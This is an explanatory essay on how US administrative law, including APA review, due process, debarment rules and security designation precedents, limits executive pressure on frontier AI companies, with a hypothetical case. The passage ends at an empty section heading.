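# Administrative law as a check on executive pressure against frontier AI companies

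## What administrative law requires before the government penalises a company

The United States government can put pressure on an AI company as a customer, by ceasing to buy from it; as a regulator, by refusing it a licence or restricting its exports; or as a sovereign, by compelling it to hand over its product. Different legal rules govern each role, so the company's protection depends heavily on which role officials choose.

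Administrative law governs how executive agencies use the powers that legislatures give them. The main US statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed by Congress in 1946 and now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The Act covers most federal agencies and contains nothing specific to AI. It became important to frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, in 2026, when the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since September 2025) designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company sued. The precedents for such disputes come from cases about airbags, census forms, disability benefits and liquor sales in a small town.

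### Getting into court

Unless another statute provides for review, section 704 of the APA lets a company challenge only "final agency action", and only where no other court offers an adequate remedy. A supplier that claims the government broke a contract must therefore usually go to a specialised contract tribunal. Where Congress has created a special review procedure for a type of decision, section 703 requires the challenger to use it. Challenges to one kind of supply chain exclusion, for example, can be heard only by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In an APA suit, a court can cancel a decision but cannot award damages.

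Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's decision is "final" only if it completes the agency's process and either settles rights or obligations or carries legal consequences. Ranchers and irrigation districts had sued over a federal wildlife agency's opinion that a water project endangered protected fish. Although the opinion was formally advisory, the Court treated it as final because the agency had finished deliberating and its conclusion had legal consequences. Hickman (2023) notes that the justices presented this test as a summary of older cases, and it remains the framework for deciding finality.

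Judges apply the test pragmatically. A press release can qualify if it binds people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed this in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), citing a case in which an environmental agency had used a press release to announce a bar on certain pesticide studies. A company also doesn't have to ask the agency to reconsider before suing, unless the agency's rules require an appeal and suspend the decision in the meantime.

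Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the requirement of legal consequences seems in effect to stop courts from reviewing an agency's non-binding statements until the agency enforces them. An official who only warns a company may therefore get it to comply without making a decision that a court can review.

### The agency's authority

Once a case is properly in court, section 706 sets out the grounds on which judges must set a decision aside. Four of them matter here:

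- The decision is arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion.
- It violates a constitutional right.
- It exceeds the agency's statutory authority.
- The agency skipped a procedure that the law requires.

Section 558(b) also bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order except "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". An agency that wants to punish a company must therefore identify a power that Congress gave it, and cannot rely on general displeasure with the company.

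Courts now decide how far an agency's statutory power reaches. From 1984 until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), relying on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, within limits that the courts determine.

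Bolinder (2026) explains that, under *Loper Bright*, a court must identify the grant of authority, define its breadth and decide whether the agency stayed within it before considering whether the agency acted reasonably. This helps a company facing a security label more on the meaning of the statute than on the facts. A judge will decide independently what a statutory phrase such as "supply chain risk" covers. But whether a particular supplier poses that risk is partly a prediction about facts, and *Loper Bright* did not change how courts defer to agencies on such predictions, including the extra weight they give to executive judgments about national security.

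### Reasons and the record

An agency that has the power to act must also explain why it did. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, which concerned a safety standard requiring car manufacturers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The industry planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach. The federal road safety agency concluded that many people would detach them and doubted that the rule would save enough lives to justify its cost, so in 1981 it scrapped the whole requirement.

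The justices found a hole in the logic. The weakness of detachable belts might justify dropping that option, but it did not count against airbags, which the agency itself still considered effective. The agency had not devoted a single sentence to an airbags-only rule. The Court sent the matter back and set out the faults that normally make a decision arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
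- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or the agency's expertise.

Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of the duty to give reasons, though it demands more of the explanation than of the result. In *State Farm*, the Court described its review as narrow, disclaimed any power to substitute its judgment for the agency's, and accepted that an agency may act on uncertain evidence. But the agency may not simply cite "substantial uncertainty". It must discuss the evidence that exists and connect it to the choice. An agency that reverses a settled position must also give reasons for the change. *State Farm* applied that rule to a regulation, but similar logic would make it harder for a department to defend condemning a supplier that it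 had cleared for sensitive work a few months earlier.

Judges test the explanation against the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it made its decision. Government lawyers cannot defend the decision with new reasons after the company sues; the Supreme Court rejected that attempt in *State Farm*. The rule also limits the company, which normally cannot question officials under oath or introduce new evidence to show that the decision was wrong. Courts sometimes allow outside evidence, however. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used it to understand a technology that the agency's record did not cover, and courts may also admit it if the challenger shows bad faith.

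The U.S. Supreme Court considered bad faith in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record, which grew by more than 12,000 pages during the lawsuit, showed that he had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. Staff then approached other parts of the government to find a department willing to request the data, and helped write the request when the Justice Department eventually agreed.

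In the census case, the Court held that the stated reason appeared to be contrived and that accepting it would make judicial review "an empty ritual". This doctrine, usually called pretext, is narrow. An agency head may arrive with a preference and ask staff to find legal support for it. Political motives do not invalidate a decision, and neither does an unstated reason that accompanies a genuine stated one. In the census case, the only stated reason seemed to be false, and the challengers had an unusually large record with which to prove it.

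Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had for the first time struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He argued that opponents can allege bad motives behind almost any controversial decision, and that courts should presume officials acted properly. The objection is serious because a loose pretext rule would turn many policy disputes into inquiries into officials' private thoughts. The majority answered that evidence like that in this case is rare. A company that can show only suspicious timing will therefore probably struggle to prove pretext.

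### Notice and a chance to respond

The APA is only half of the protection. Under the Fifth Amendment the federal government may not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and companies benefit from that guarantee too. To decide how much process an agency owes, courts use three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- the private interest at stake
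- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the likely value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court rejected George Eldridge's argument that he should have had a full hearing before losing his disability benefits. Officials had already given him a questionnaire, told him their tentative conclusion and let him reply in writing, and he could have a hearing afterwards. Due process does not always require a trial, and for a company it may mean a letter with the evidence attached and a couple of weeks to answer it.

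The timing of a company's chance to respond can matter more than its formality. In the cases that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed, an agency planning to label an organisation a security risk had to give notice, disclose the unclassified material it relied on and accept a written rebuttal, all before the label took effect. An agency may act before hearing the organisation's response if it can show urgency. The standard example is a suspected terrorist financier, who could move the money if warned.

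These requirements apply only if the government takes away something that the Constitution protects, which is a problem for suppliers because nobody has a right to have the government as a customer. Reputation is a more promising basis for a claim. A Wisconsin statute let local officials forbid sales of liquor to people who drank to excess. Under it, a police chief posted notices in every liquor outlet in the town of Hartford banning sales or gifts to one resident for a year, with no warning to the resident and no chance to object. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials could not brand a person in this way without notice and an opportunity to be heard.

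Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the principle in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Police had publicised a man's arrest for shoplifting, and he sued over the harm to his reputation and lost. The Court held that damage to reputation is not enough by itself. It reinterpreted the liquor case, saying the Hartford resident had won because the notices also removed a legal right, the right to buy alcohol like everybody else. Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma-plus".

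Under the stigma-plus test, a company that loses customers because a cabinet secretary calls it disloyal has suffered only stigma and will probably have no due process claim, however large its losses. If the secretary also makes the company ineligible for federal contracts, it loses the right to compete for them on the same terms as others, which courts treat as a clear "plus". A company can also bring a claim without a "plus" if the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade, but this is hard to prove.

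### Mistakes and remedies

Courts excuse agency mistakes that made no difference. Section 706 requires them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", better known as harmless error. In the census case, the Secretary had left citizenship out of an early report to Congress, but the Court considered that any breach would have been harmless because a later report fully informed Congress of the plan. Federal courts in California apply the doctrine sparingly, excusing a mistake only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or on the substance of the decision.

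While a case is pending, section 705 lets a court postpone a decision's effective date to prevent irreparable injury. A preliminary injunction has a similar effect because it temporarily forbids officials to enforce the decision. Either can help a company more than winning the case two years later. A higher court may then stay the order, which suspends the protection during an appeal.

After judgment the main remedy is vacatur, which cancels the unlawful decision. The alternative is remand without vacatur, in which the court returns the decision to the agency for correction but leaves it in force. A blacklisted company can therefore win its case and still remain on the list. Judges choose between the two remedies by weighing the seriousness of the agency's errors against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. One appeals court left an environmental decision in force partly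 because vacatur might have led to regional blackouts.

A court may also issue a declaratory judgment, which states the law without ordering anyone to do anything, or a permanent injunction, which controls what officials do in future. To get an injunction, a company must show irreparable injury that money would not remedy, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order.

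### An invented case

Suppose a Department of Ports buys scheduling software from a company called Larch. In a letter to Larch, copied to all the department's contractors, the Secretary of Ports calls the company a threat to port security, permanently excludes it from the department's contracts and forbids the contractors to do any business with it. The Secretary relies on a statute that permits excluding suppliers likely to sabotage port systems, but only after a written finding that no milder measure would work. The department's file contains a two-page memorandum dated the day after the letter and a security audit that Larch passed in the spring. A month before the letter, Larch's founder attacked the Secretary's policies on television.

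The letter is final because it comes from the head of the department and takes effect at once. If the Secretary had instead written that the department "is considering its options", Larch would probably have no APA case yet, even if half its customers had already left.

The ban on contractors' dealings with Larch is the easiest part to defeat, because the statute allows the department to exclude a supplier but not to organise a boycott. The ban therefore fails under both section 706 and section 558(b). Larch also has a good argument against the exclusion. After *Loper Bright*, the judge will decide what "sabotage" means, and criticism on television is very different from sabotage.

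The written finding on milder measures is missing. Nobody can be sure that the Secretary would have done the same if the finding had been made, since the department might have restricted Larch's access to sensitive systems and kept the rest of the contract. That uncertainty counts against the department if it argues that the omission was harmless.

The department's reasons are also open to challenge. The memorandum postdates the decision it supposedly supports and doesn't address the audit, which the department already had. At the hearing, a government lawyer suggests that Larch's overseas programmers are the real danger. That may be true, but the argument comes too late. Larch's pretext argument is weaker. The television interview is suspicious, but it proves little unless an email turns up in which the Secretary tells staff to find a justification. Punishing Larch for its founder's speech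 could also violate the First Amendment, which is a separate claim with its own tests.

Larch can show both the stigma and the lost eligibility needed for its due process claim. Under the *Mathews* factors, its interest is large, the ignored audit suggests a real risk of error, and a fortnight's notice would have put little burden on the department. The answer would be different if investigators had caught somebody tampering with the software that weekend.

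Larch should get the boycott vacated, and probably the exclusion too, because the errors are substantive. If the missing finding had been the only fault, the judge might have left the exclusion in force while the Secretary wrote one. Whatever the court decides, the department can decline to renew Larch's contract when it expires, because the law protects only Larch's right to compete for the work.

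### Which levers the APA reaches

The Larch letter was a formal decision under a statute that allows ordinary review. An administration has other ways to influence an AI company, and several of them fall largely outside the APA.

| Lever | What the government does | Is APA review normally available? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract termination | Ends a contract or stops buying | Usually not; the company brings a contract claim elsewhere |
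| Debarment | Bars the company from federal contracts for a set period | Yes, once the decision is final |
| Supply chain exclusion | Removes the company from sensitive systems as a security risk | Depends on the statute: a district court has reviewed a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, while exclusions under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 go only to the D.C. Circuit under a special procedure |
| Export control | Restricts sales or access abroad | Usually not; Congress has exempted most of these decisions |
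| Compelled supply | Orders the company to provide its product | Uncertain; the Defense Production Act, the main statute, has its own exemptions |
| Informal threat | Warns that it may use another lever | Usually not, until officials carry out the threat |

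## Ordinary debarment: how contractors are excluded and what courts have required

Debarment is the government's ordinary way to stop buying from a company it does not trust. Agencies normally use it against contractors that have bribed officials, rigged bids or charged for work they never did. The procedure is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook most federal agencies follow when they buy goods and services. It provides a baseline for judging the supply chain statutes, which let an agency exclude a supplier without following the debarment procedure.

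The government is rewriting the FAR. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began posting replacement text for agencies to use before formal adoption. Virtually all agencies now use it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). This interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, leaves debarment in subpart 9.4 under the same section numbers and keeps the ban on using it as punishment. On September 18, 2026 the Council formally proposed a new version of Part 9, which contains the debarment rules, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final rule. Details may still change, because some of the formal proposals go further than the interim text, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

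### Grounds for debarment

Under the codified rules, *Subpart 9.4* (2026), each agency's suspending and debarring official decides whether to exclude a contractor. The permitted grounds include:

- a criminal conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, bid-rigging, tax evasion or another offence that shows a lack of business honesty
- misconduct that the agency itself proves, such as wilful failure to perform a contract, a history of poor performance or a knowing failure to disclose credible evidence of fraud
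- any other cause that is serious enough to affect the contractor's "present responsibility"

"Present responsibility" means, roughly, that the government can trust the company with its work now.

The listed grounds do not mention public criticism of the government or refusal to accept proposed contract terms. In the hypothetical case of Larch, the Secretary of Ports would have had to rely on the catch-all at the end of the list. A department could argue that a supplier that might withhold its product in an emergency is not responsible, whatever its motives. That argument has some force against a company that has already broken a promise to deliver, but less against one that openly refuses a term before signing, because the department knows what it would be getting and can buy from another supplier.

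### Why debarment may not punish

Agencies may debar a company only in the public interest and for the government's protection, and "not for purposes of punishment". One reason for this limit is that an executive branch official decides, without a judge or jury, and needs less proof than a criminal court would. That procedure is easier to defend when the government is protecting itself as a buyer from future losses than when it is punishing past conduct.

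The official does not have to debar a company, even for a proven offence. *Subpart 9.4* lists 17 factors to weigh, including whether the company reported the problem, cooperated with investigators, disciplined those responsible and improved its controls. A company that cheated under its previous managers may therefore escape debarment if it has replaced them. But once the agency has established a ground for debarment, the company has the burden of showing that it is now responsible and that debarment is unnecessary.

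Officials can formally comply with the ban on punishment fairly easily, since they can describe almost any exclusion as protective. The ban helps a company most when officials have openly said they want to make an example of it, or when the file lists no future risk that excluding the company would reduce.

### From notice to decision

The official first sends the company a notice of proposed debarment, which must identify the ground and describe the conduct in enough detail for the company to answer. The company may submit information and arguments within 30 days of receiving the notice, in writing, in person or through a representative. To create a factual dispute, it must give specific facts that contradict the notice, because a general denial is not enough.

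If the company raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must let the company appear with a lawyer, submit documents, call witnesses and confront anyone the agency presents. The agency must also prepare written findings of fact. If there is no such dispute, the official decides from the documents, normally within 45 days after the record closes.

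The agency must prove the ground for debarment by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not), unless a court has already convicted the company or entered judgment against it. Debarment should generally last no more than three years. The official may extend it to protect the government, but not solely on the facts behind the original decision.

An agency that believes it cannot wait may suspend the company instead. Suspension requires less proof and is supposed to be temporary.

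| | Debarment | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exclude a company for a set period | Exclude it while an investigation or legal proceedings continue |
| Proof | A conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence | "Adequate evidence"; an indictment is enough |
| When new contracts stop | When the agency proposes debarment | When the agency suspends the company |
| Time to respond | 30 days after receiving the notice | 30 days after receiving the notice, with the suspension already in force |
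| Hearing on disputed facts | Yes, unless the case rests on a conviction or civil judgment | Yes, unless there is an indictment or prosecutors advise that a hearing would harm related proceedings |
| Usual maximum | Three years | 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for more time; longer if legal proceedings have begun |

One weakness in the protection, shown in the table, is that a company loses access to new contracts as soon as the agency *proposes* to debar it. Its 30 days to respond therefore run while it is already excluded. An official may, but need not, first send a "pre-notice letter", which does not exclude the company. Grants and loans fall under a separate system, in which a proposed debarment does not normally exclude anyone by itself (Federal Register, 2024). *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (Federal Register, 2025)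 brought the two systems closer together but kept immediate exclusion for contractors.

This gives officials leverage before they have proved anything. Many companies would rather settle than wait, and the rules allow an "administrative agreement" to resolve the case. Such an agreement can impose sensible reforms on a dishonest contractor, but it can also produce concessions without a final decision for a court to review.

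### What an exclusion covers

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing and property agency, runs a public database of excluded companies that other agencies must check before awarding a contract. An exclusion applies throughout the executive branch, although an agency head may make an exception by stating compelling reasons in writing. The exclusion covers all divisions of the company unless the decision is narrower. It covers affiliated companies only if the official names them and gives them notice and a chance to respond.

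Debarment doesn't automatically end existing contracts. Agencies may let them continue, but need compelling reasons to add new work, exercise options or extend the term. An AI company could therefore keep serving a department for months after its debarment, then lose the work when the contract ran out.

Debarment also has a limited effect on subcontracting. A government contractor may not give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless it has a compelling reason and notifies the contracting officer beforehand. This restriction does not cover commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include standard software that the company sells to everybody. Contractors may still deal with the company in business unrelated to the government. For example, a defence manufacturer could use a debarred AI developer's model to answer questions from its civilian customers.

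Subpart 9.4 also doesn't cover "other transaction agreements", which are flexible agreements outside the usual procurement rules. The Pentagon often uses them for prototypes, including AI systems. Agencies declined to extend the subpart to these agreements when they revised it in 2025, as Wiley Rein reports in *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule to Harmonize (Almost) Procurement and Nonprocurement*. A company working only under such an agreement may have to rely more heavily on the APA and the Constitution.

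### How the courts shaped the procedure

Many of these safeguards grew out of litigation. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the D.C. Circuit considered a trading company's five-year debarment by the Commodity Credit Corporation, a farm-support body within the Department of Agriculture. The agency had accused the company of misusing official inspection certificates. It had no debarment regulations, and it gave the company no hearing and no findings explaining its decision.

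The government argued that nobody has a right to a public contract. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, agreed, but wrote that officials still could not declare somebody ineligible arbitrarily. A company that loses one contract can bid for the next, whereas debarment stops it from bidding and puts the government's authority behind an accusation. The court held that debarment required published standards and procedures, with specific charges, a chance to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and findings based on the resulting record.

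In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Navy could suspend a contractor briefly without warning, but not for a year. The court thought the company had to receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them within about a month. That reasoning helps explain why the current rules let agencies suspend a company before hearing from it.

*Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980) applied due process to a less formal kind of exclusion. Old Dominion supplied American military bases overseas and depended almost entirely on government business. After auditors reported irregularities, contracting officers found that the company lacked integrity and refused to give it further work. Nobody told Old Dominion about the accusation until it had lost the contracts, and the finding was likely to count against it at other bases.

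The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to hear the charges as soon as possible, so that it could respond before it lost the work. The court did not require a trial or even a full debarment hearing. Complying would have taken the military little effort, since an officer only had to tell the company what the auditors had found and read its answer. *Old Dominion* remains useful to other suppliers because the government had never formally debarred the company. But the company's circumstances were extreme, and one with thousands of private customers would find it harder to show that a similar finding had destroyed its business.

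An agency must also base its final decision on the grounds it gave in the notice. In *Friedler v. GSA* (2017), a federal district court in Washington ruled against a debarment because the agency had relied on grounds that weren't in the notice. A company can't rebut an accusation it hasn't seen. If an agency proposes to debar an AI developer for poor cybersecurity but then debars it for its attitude in negotiations, the developer will have had 30 days to respond to the cybersecurity charge and no chance to respond to the actual grounds.

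### Exclusion without a formal decision

Officials can avoid the debarment procedure by quietly refusing to give a company any work. Courts call this de facto debarment. In *Art-Metal v. Solomon* (1978), the GSA faced a corruption scandal and stopped awarding contracts to a furniture manufacturer while investigators looked into allegations against the company. The agency had neither suspended nor debarred it. The federal district court in Washington found that the GSA had in effect excluded Art-Metal, and ruled that it could not do so without following the proper procedures, even though the unfinished investigation might have justified a formal suspension.

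To prove de facto debarment, a company generally has to show that an agency has either said it will award the company no future contracts or demonstrated this by its conduct. The Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court that hears many disputes with the government, stated this test in *TLT Construction v. United States* (2001). The D.C. Circuit had earlier looked for a systematic effort to reject all of a company's offers in *Commercial Drapery Contractors v. United States* (1998).

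Few companies can meet this test. Losing one competition proves little, because another bidder may have been cheaper or better. Even a string of losses may have several explanations, and careful officials who blacklist a company do not put it in writing. Winning a single contract during the same period can badly weaken the claim.

In *Trifax v. District of Columbia* (2003), a company that supplied health-care workers to Washington's city government lost some contracts after the city's inspector general published reports criticising it. Trifax sued for violation of due process, but it had continued to win other public work. The D.C. Circuit held that the stigma-plus rule required Trifax to show either formal exclusion or an effect so broad that it largely prevented the company from pursuing its trade, and that Trifax had shown neither.

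Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how these precedents apply to a large AI developer. Four technology trade associations argued in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon's supply chain exclusion was a de facto debarment. Once a six-month transition ended, they wrote, Anthropic would have "virtually no way" to reach the Pentagon market, directly or through other contractors. The government replied that it had only excluded Anthropic's software from use in performing Pentagon contracts, and had not debarred the company or broadly prevented it from pursuing its trade.

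Each side had a reasonable argument under a different part of the case law. A department that announces a general exclusion provides direct evidence that most companies lack, so the associations' case was much easier to prove than one based on lost bids. The government had the stronger argument about the trade as a whole, because a developer with large commercial sales can survive without military customers. Much therefore depends on whether a court considers access to one department or the company's entire business.

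### The government's freedom to choose its suppliers

The law of debarment operates alongside an older principle that favours the government. In 1936 Congress required many federal suppliers to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins set the steel industry's wage using very broad regions, and several producers, including Lukens Steel, sued. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the producers had no legal right to base a suit on, because the government, like a private buyer, could decide whom to deal with and on what terms. The justices also worried that lawsuits by would-be suppliers would disrupt public purchasing.

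Congress passed the APA six years later, and courts became more willing to hear such cases. The D.C. Circuit allowed a disappointed bidder to challenge an unlawful award in *Scanwell Laboratories v. Shaffer* (1970). Agencies must now follow procurement statutes and their own rules when they choose a supplier, but *Perkins* still matters because those rules let agencies decide what they need. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, it still accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

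This freedom is reasonable because a military commander should not have to buy a system with restrictions that make it unsuitable for a mission, and a hearing for every rejected supplier would make purchasing unworkable. But it also lets officials exclude a company without accusing it of anything. For example, a department could require every AI supplier to permit any lawful use of its models. A developer that refused would lose the work and probably have no debarment claim. Its case would be stronger if the department then told other agencies not to hire it, because that goes beyond choosing a product.

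### Suits over terminated contracts

A company can also struggle to get a contract reinstated after the government terminates it. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims, where the main remedy is money. The court can issue injunctions in disputes over the award of new contracts, but it generally cannot order an agency to resume a terminated contract.

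The APA's permission to sue the government does not apply where another statute that allows suits against the government forbids the relief sought. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit distinguished contract claims from other claims by looking at the source of the right and the type of relief. A company has a contract claim if it argues that an agency promised to buy from it until June. If it argues instead that an agency unlawfully declared it ineligible for all future work, its right comes from statutes, regulations or the Constitution, and a district court can usually hear the case.

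Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 made the contract route harder to avoid. The Department of Education had terminated teacher-training grants, and a district court ordered it to keep paying while a lawsuit by several states continued. In *Department of Education v. California*, five justices suspended that order. They thought the government was likely to show that the APA did not let a district court enforce a contractual obligation to pay money, even though the states had framed their complaint as a challenge to arbitrary agency action.

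In August the Court ruled in a similar case, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The agency had ended hundreds of research grants after issuing internal guidance on which subjects it would no longer fund, and a district court had cancelled both the guidance and the terminations. The justices suspended the ruling on the terminations but left the ruling on the guidance in force. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided both parts, reasoned that the district court probably had power to review the guidance but not the termination of individual grants. Four justices would have let the district court keep the whole case, and four would have suspended its entire judgment.

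Both orders were interim and concerned grants, so they do not settle every dispute about procurement contracts. Under their reasoning, though, an AI company has a better chance of staying in district court if it challenges a blacklisting policy than if it demands that a department restart payments. Even if it defeats the policy, it may need a second lawsuit to recover money under the contract. That suit may not bring in much, because federal contracts usually let the government terminate for its own convenience. The contractor can then recover its costs and a reasonable profit on completed work, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

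### When Congress names the company

All these rules restrain agencies, but Congress can exclude a supplier by statute. It did so with Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company whose antivirus software was running on US government computers. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered agencies to identify Kaspersky products and prepare to remove them. Officials feared the Russian government could use the software's deep access to spy on federal networks or damage them. Kaspersky submitted a written response, but DHS confirmed the order in December. A few days later, a new defence statute named the company and prohibited the entire federal government from using its products.

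Kaspersky challenged both measures and lost. It argued that DHS had violated the APA, but the D.C. Circuit did not decide that question in *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS* (2018). Congress had independently banned the software by statute, so cancelling the DHS order would not have restored any sales.

Kaspersky challenged the statute under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. The statute clearly singled out the company, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether losing federal business was a punishment. The court compared the law with historical punishments, asked whether it reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and looked for evidence that Congress had meant to punish. It concluded that Congress was protecting government networks from a plausible threat. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else, and Congress did not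 have to wait for proof that Russia had already exploited the software.

Congress can therefore ban federal purchases from a company without sending it a notice, waiting 30 days or compiling an administrative record. But it must pass a bill through both chambers and obtain the president's signature or override a veto, which is much harder than sending a letter. An American AI developer might also have a stronger constitutional defence than Kaspersky had. If legislators excluded the developer because of its public opinions, without evidence of a security threat, a court would have more reason to find that they intended to punish it, and the company could also bring a First Amendment claim.

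## Blacklisting groups and firms with foreign ties: from terrorist lists to Chinese military companies

Congress usually describes the kind of organisation it is worried about and tells a cabinet secretary to keep a list. It seldom names a company itself, though it did so with Kaspersky. Several of the statutes that create these lists do not require the secretary to warn an organisation before adding it.

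Since 2001, federal appeals courts have added that requirement under the Fifth Amendment. The first cases concerned groups that the State Department considered terrorist, and the latest concern Chinese manufacturers of drones and car sensors. These cases are the closest precedents for an American company that the government calls a security risk, because officials repeatedly argued in them that national security excused the government from hearing the other side first.

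### Warning an alleged terrorist group

The Anti-Terrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 lets the Secretary of State designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation if the Secretary finds that it is foreign, engages in terrorism and threatens American nationals or national security. Banks then block the group's money, its representatives cannot enter the country, and anybody who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime. Under the original statute, a designation lasted two years and the Secretary could renew it.

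The group had no part in the decision. The Secretary compiled a file, which could include press stories, hearsay and classified reports. The group could ask the D.C. Circuit for review within 30 days of publication, but the judges looked only at the Secretary's file. Judge Sentelle (2001) wrote in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* that their task was to decide whether the Secretary, "on the face of things", had enough information to reach her conclusion.

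That case began in October 1999, when Secretary Madeleine Albright renewed the designation of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. She also added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which she considered the same organisation under another name. She gave neither group notice or a hearing.

The government argued that foreign groups without a real presence in the United States have no constitutional rights. But the council had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed a small bank account. The Secretary had found that the two groups were one, so the council's presence counted for both. An American company would not have to argue this point. The threat to the bank account meant that the groups stood to lose property as well as reputation, so *Paul v. Davis* did not defeat their claim.

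Sentelle then considered separately what process the government owed the groups and when it owed it, two questions the government had not distinguished. National security was a good reason to limit disclosure, so officials could keep classified material secret, and they did not have to hold anything like a trial. But they had not explained why the groups should receive the rest of the evidence after the designation instead of before it. The judge drafted a two-sentence sample letter telling a group that the department was considering a designation, summarising the unclassified evidence and inviting a reply. He could not see how sending it would damage foreign policy, especially when the group was already on the list.

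The court therefore required the Secretary to give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written response before designating a group, unless the Secretary showed a "particularized need" to do so afterward, as in an emergency. In 1988 the same court had let the State Department close a Palestinian information office without a prior hearing because foreign relations were changing so quickly.

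Although the groups won, Sentelle left them on the list. He conceded that a strict application of the law might require revoking the designations, but he cited security concerns and the fact that the designations were due to expire that October. The Secretary let both groups respond, confirmed the People's Mojahedin's designation in September 2001 and designated both groups again the following month. When the People's Mojahedin sued again, the D.C. Circuit (2003) found that the Secretary had fully complied with the Constitution. Judge Roberts (2004), the future Chief Justice, wrote the opinion rejecting the council's separate challenge.

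### A second victory and a long wait

In 2004 Congress removed the two-year limit, so a designation lasted until the Secretary revoked it. The People's Mojahedin applied for revocation in July 2008. It said it had renounced violence in 2001 and surrendered its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003, and that Britain had removed it from its terrorist list. State Department officials met the group and received its evidence, but did not show the group the evidence they held.

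Secretary Condoleezza Rice refused the application in January 2009, and the department told the group one day before publishing the decision. It then gave the group a heavily redacted 20-page summary that referred to 33 exhibits. During the lawsuit, the department released newly declassified documents on the day the group's opening brief was due, and again about two weeks before its reply brief. The later batch included an allegation that the group had trained women for suicide attacks in the Iraqi city of Karbala. The group called this implausible, but by then it could make that argument only in court, where judges do not decide which intelligence reports to believe.

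In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the government argued that its failure to disclose the unclassified evidence earlier was harmless, because the most important evidence was classified and the group could never have answered it. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had relied on the whole file, and a convincing answer to the unclassified part might have changed her view of the classified part. The court also could not tell which reports she believed. One report described possible plans to attack Baghdad's international zone but stated that its ultimate sources were unknown.

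The court told the department to let the group respond to the unclassified evidence and to identify the sources it found credible. The court did not decide whether an agency may base a designation mainly on evidence that the target never sees. Judge Karen Henderson, who agreed with the result, thought earlier cases had already settled that question in the government's favor. An agency with weak unclassified evidence can therefore still argue that strong classified evidence is enough to support a designation.

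The judges again left the label in place. The department exchanged documents with the group for almost a year and then stopped without deciding. The group asked for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty. By then about 600 days had passed since the ruling, although Congress had allowed only 180 days to decide such applications. The delay also kept the group from filing a new lawsuit, because it could challenge only a decision.

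In *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012), the D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary of State four months to decide the group's delisting application and said it would remove the label itself if she missed the deadline. The department delisted the group on September 28, 2012, a few days before the deadline, according to the American Society of International Law. The application had taken more than four years. The deadline clearly forced a decision, but it is harder to know whether the group's answers to the evidence influenced the outcome. The group also had prominent American supporters, including former Attorney General Michael Mukasey.

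### Guessing at the charges

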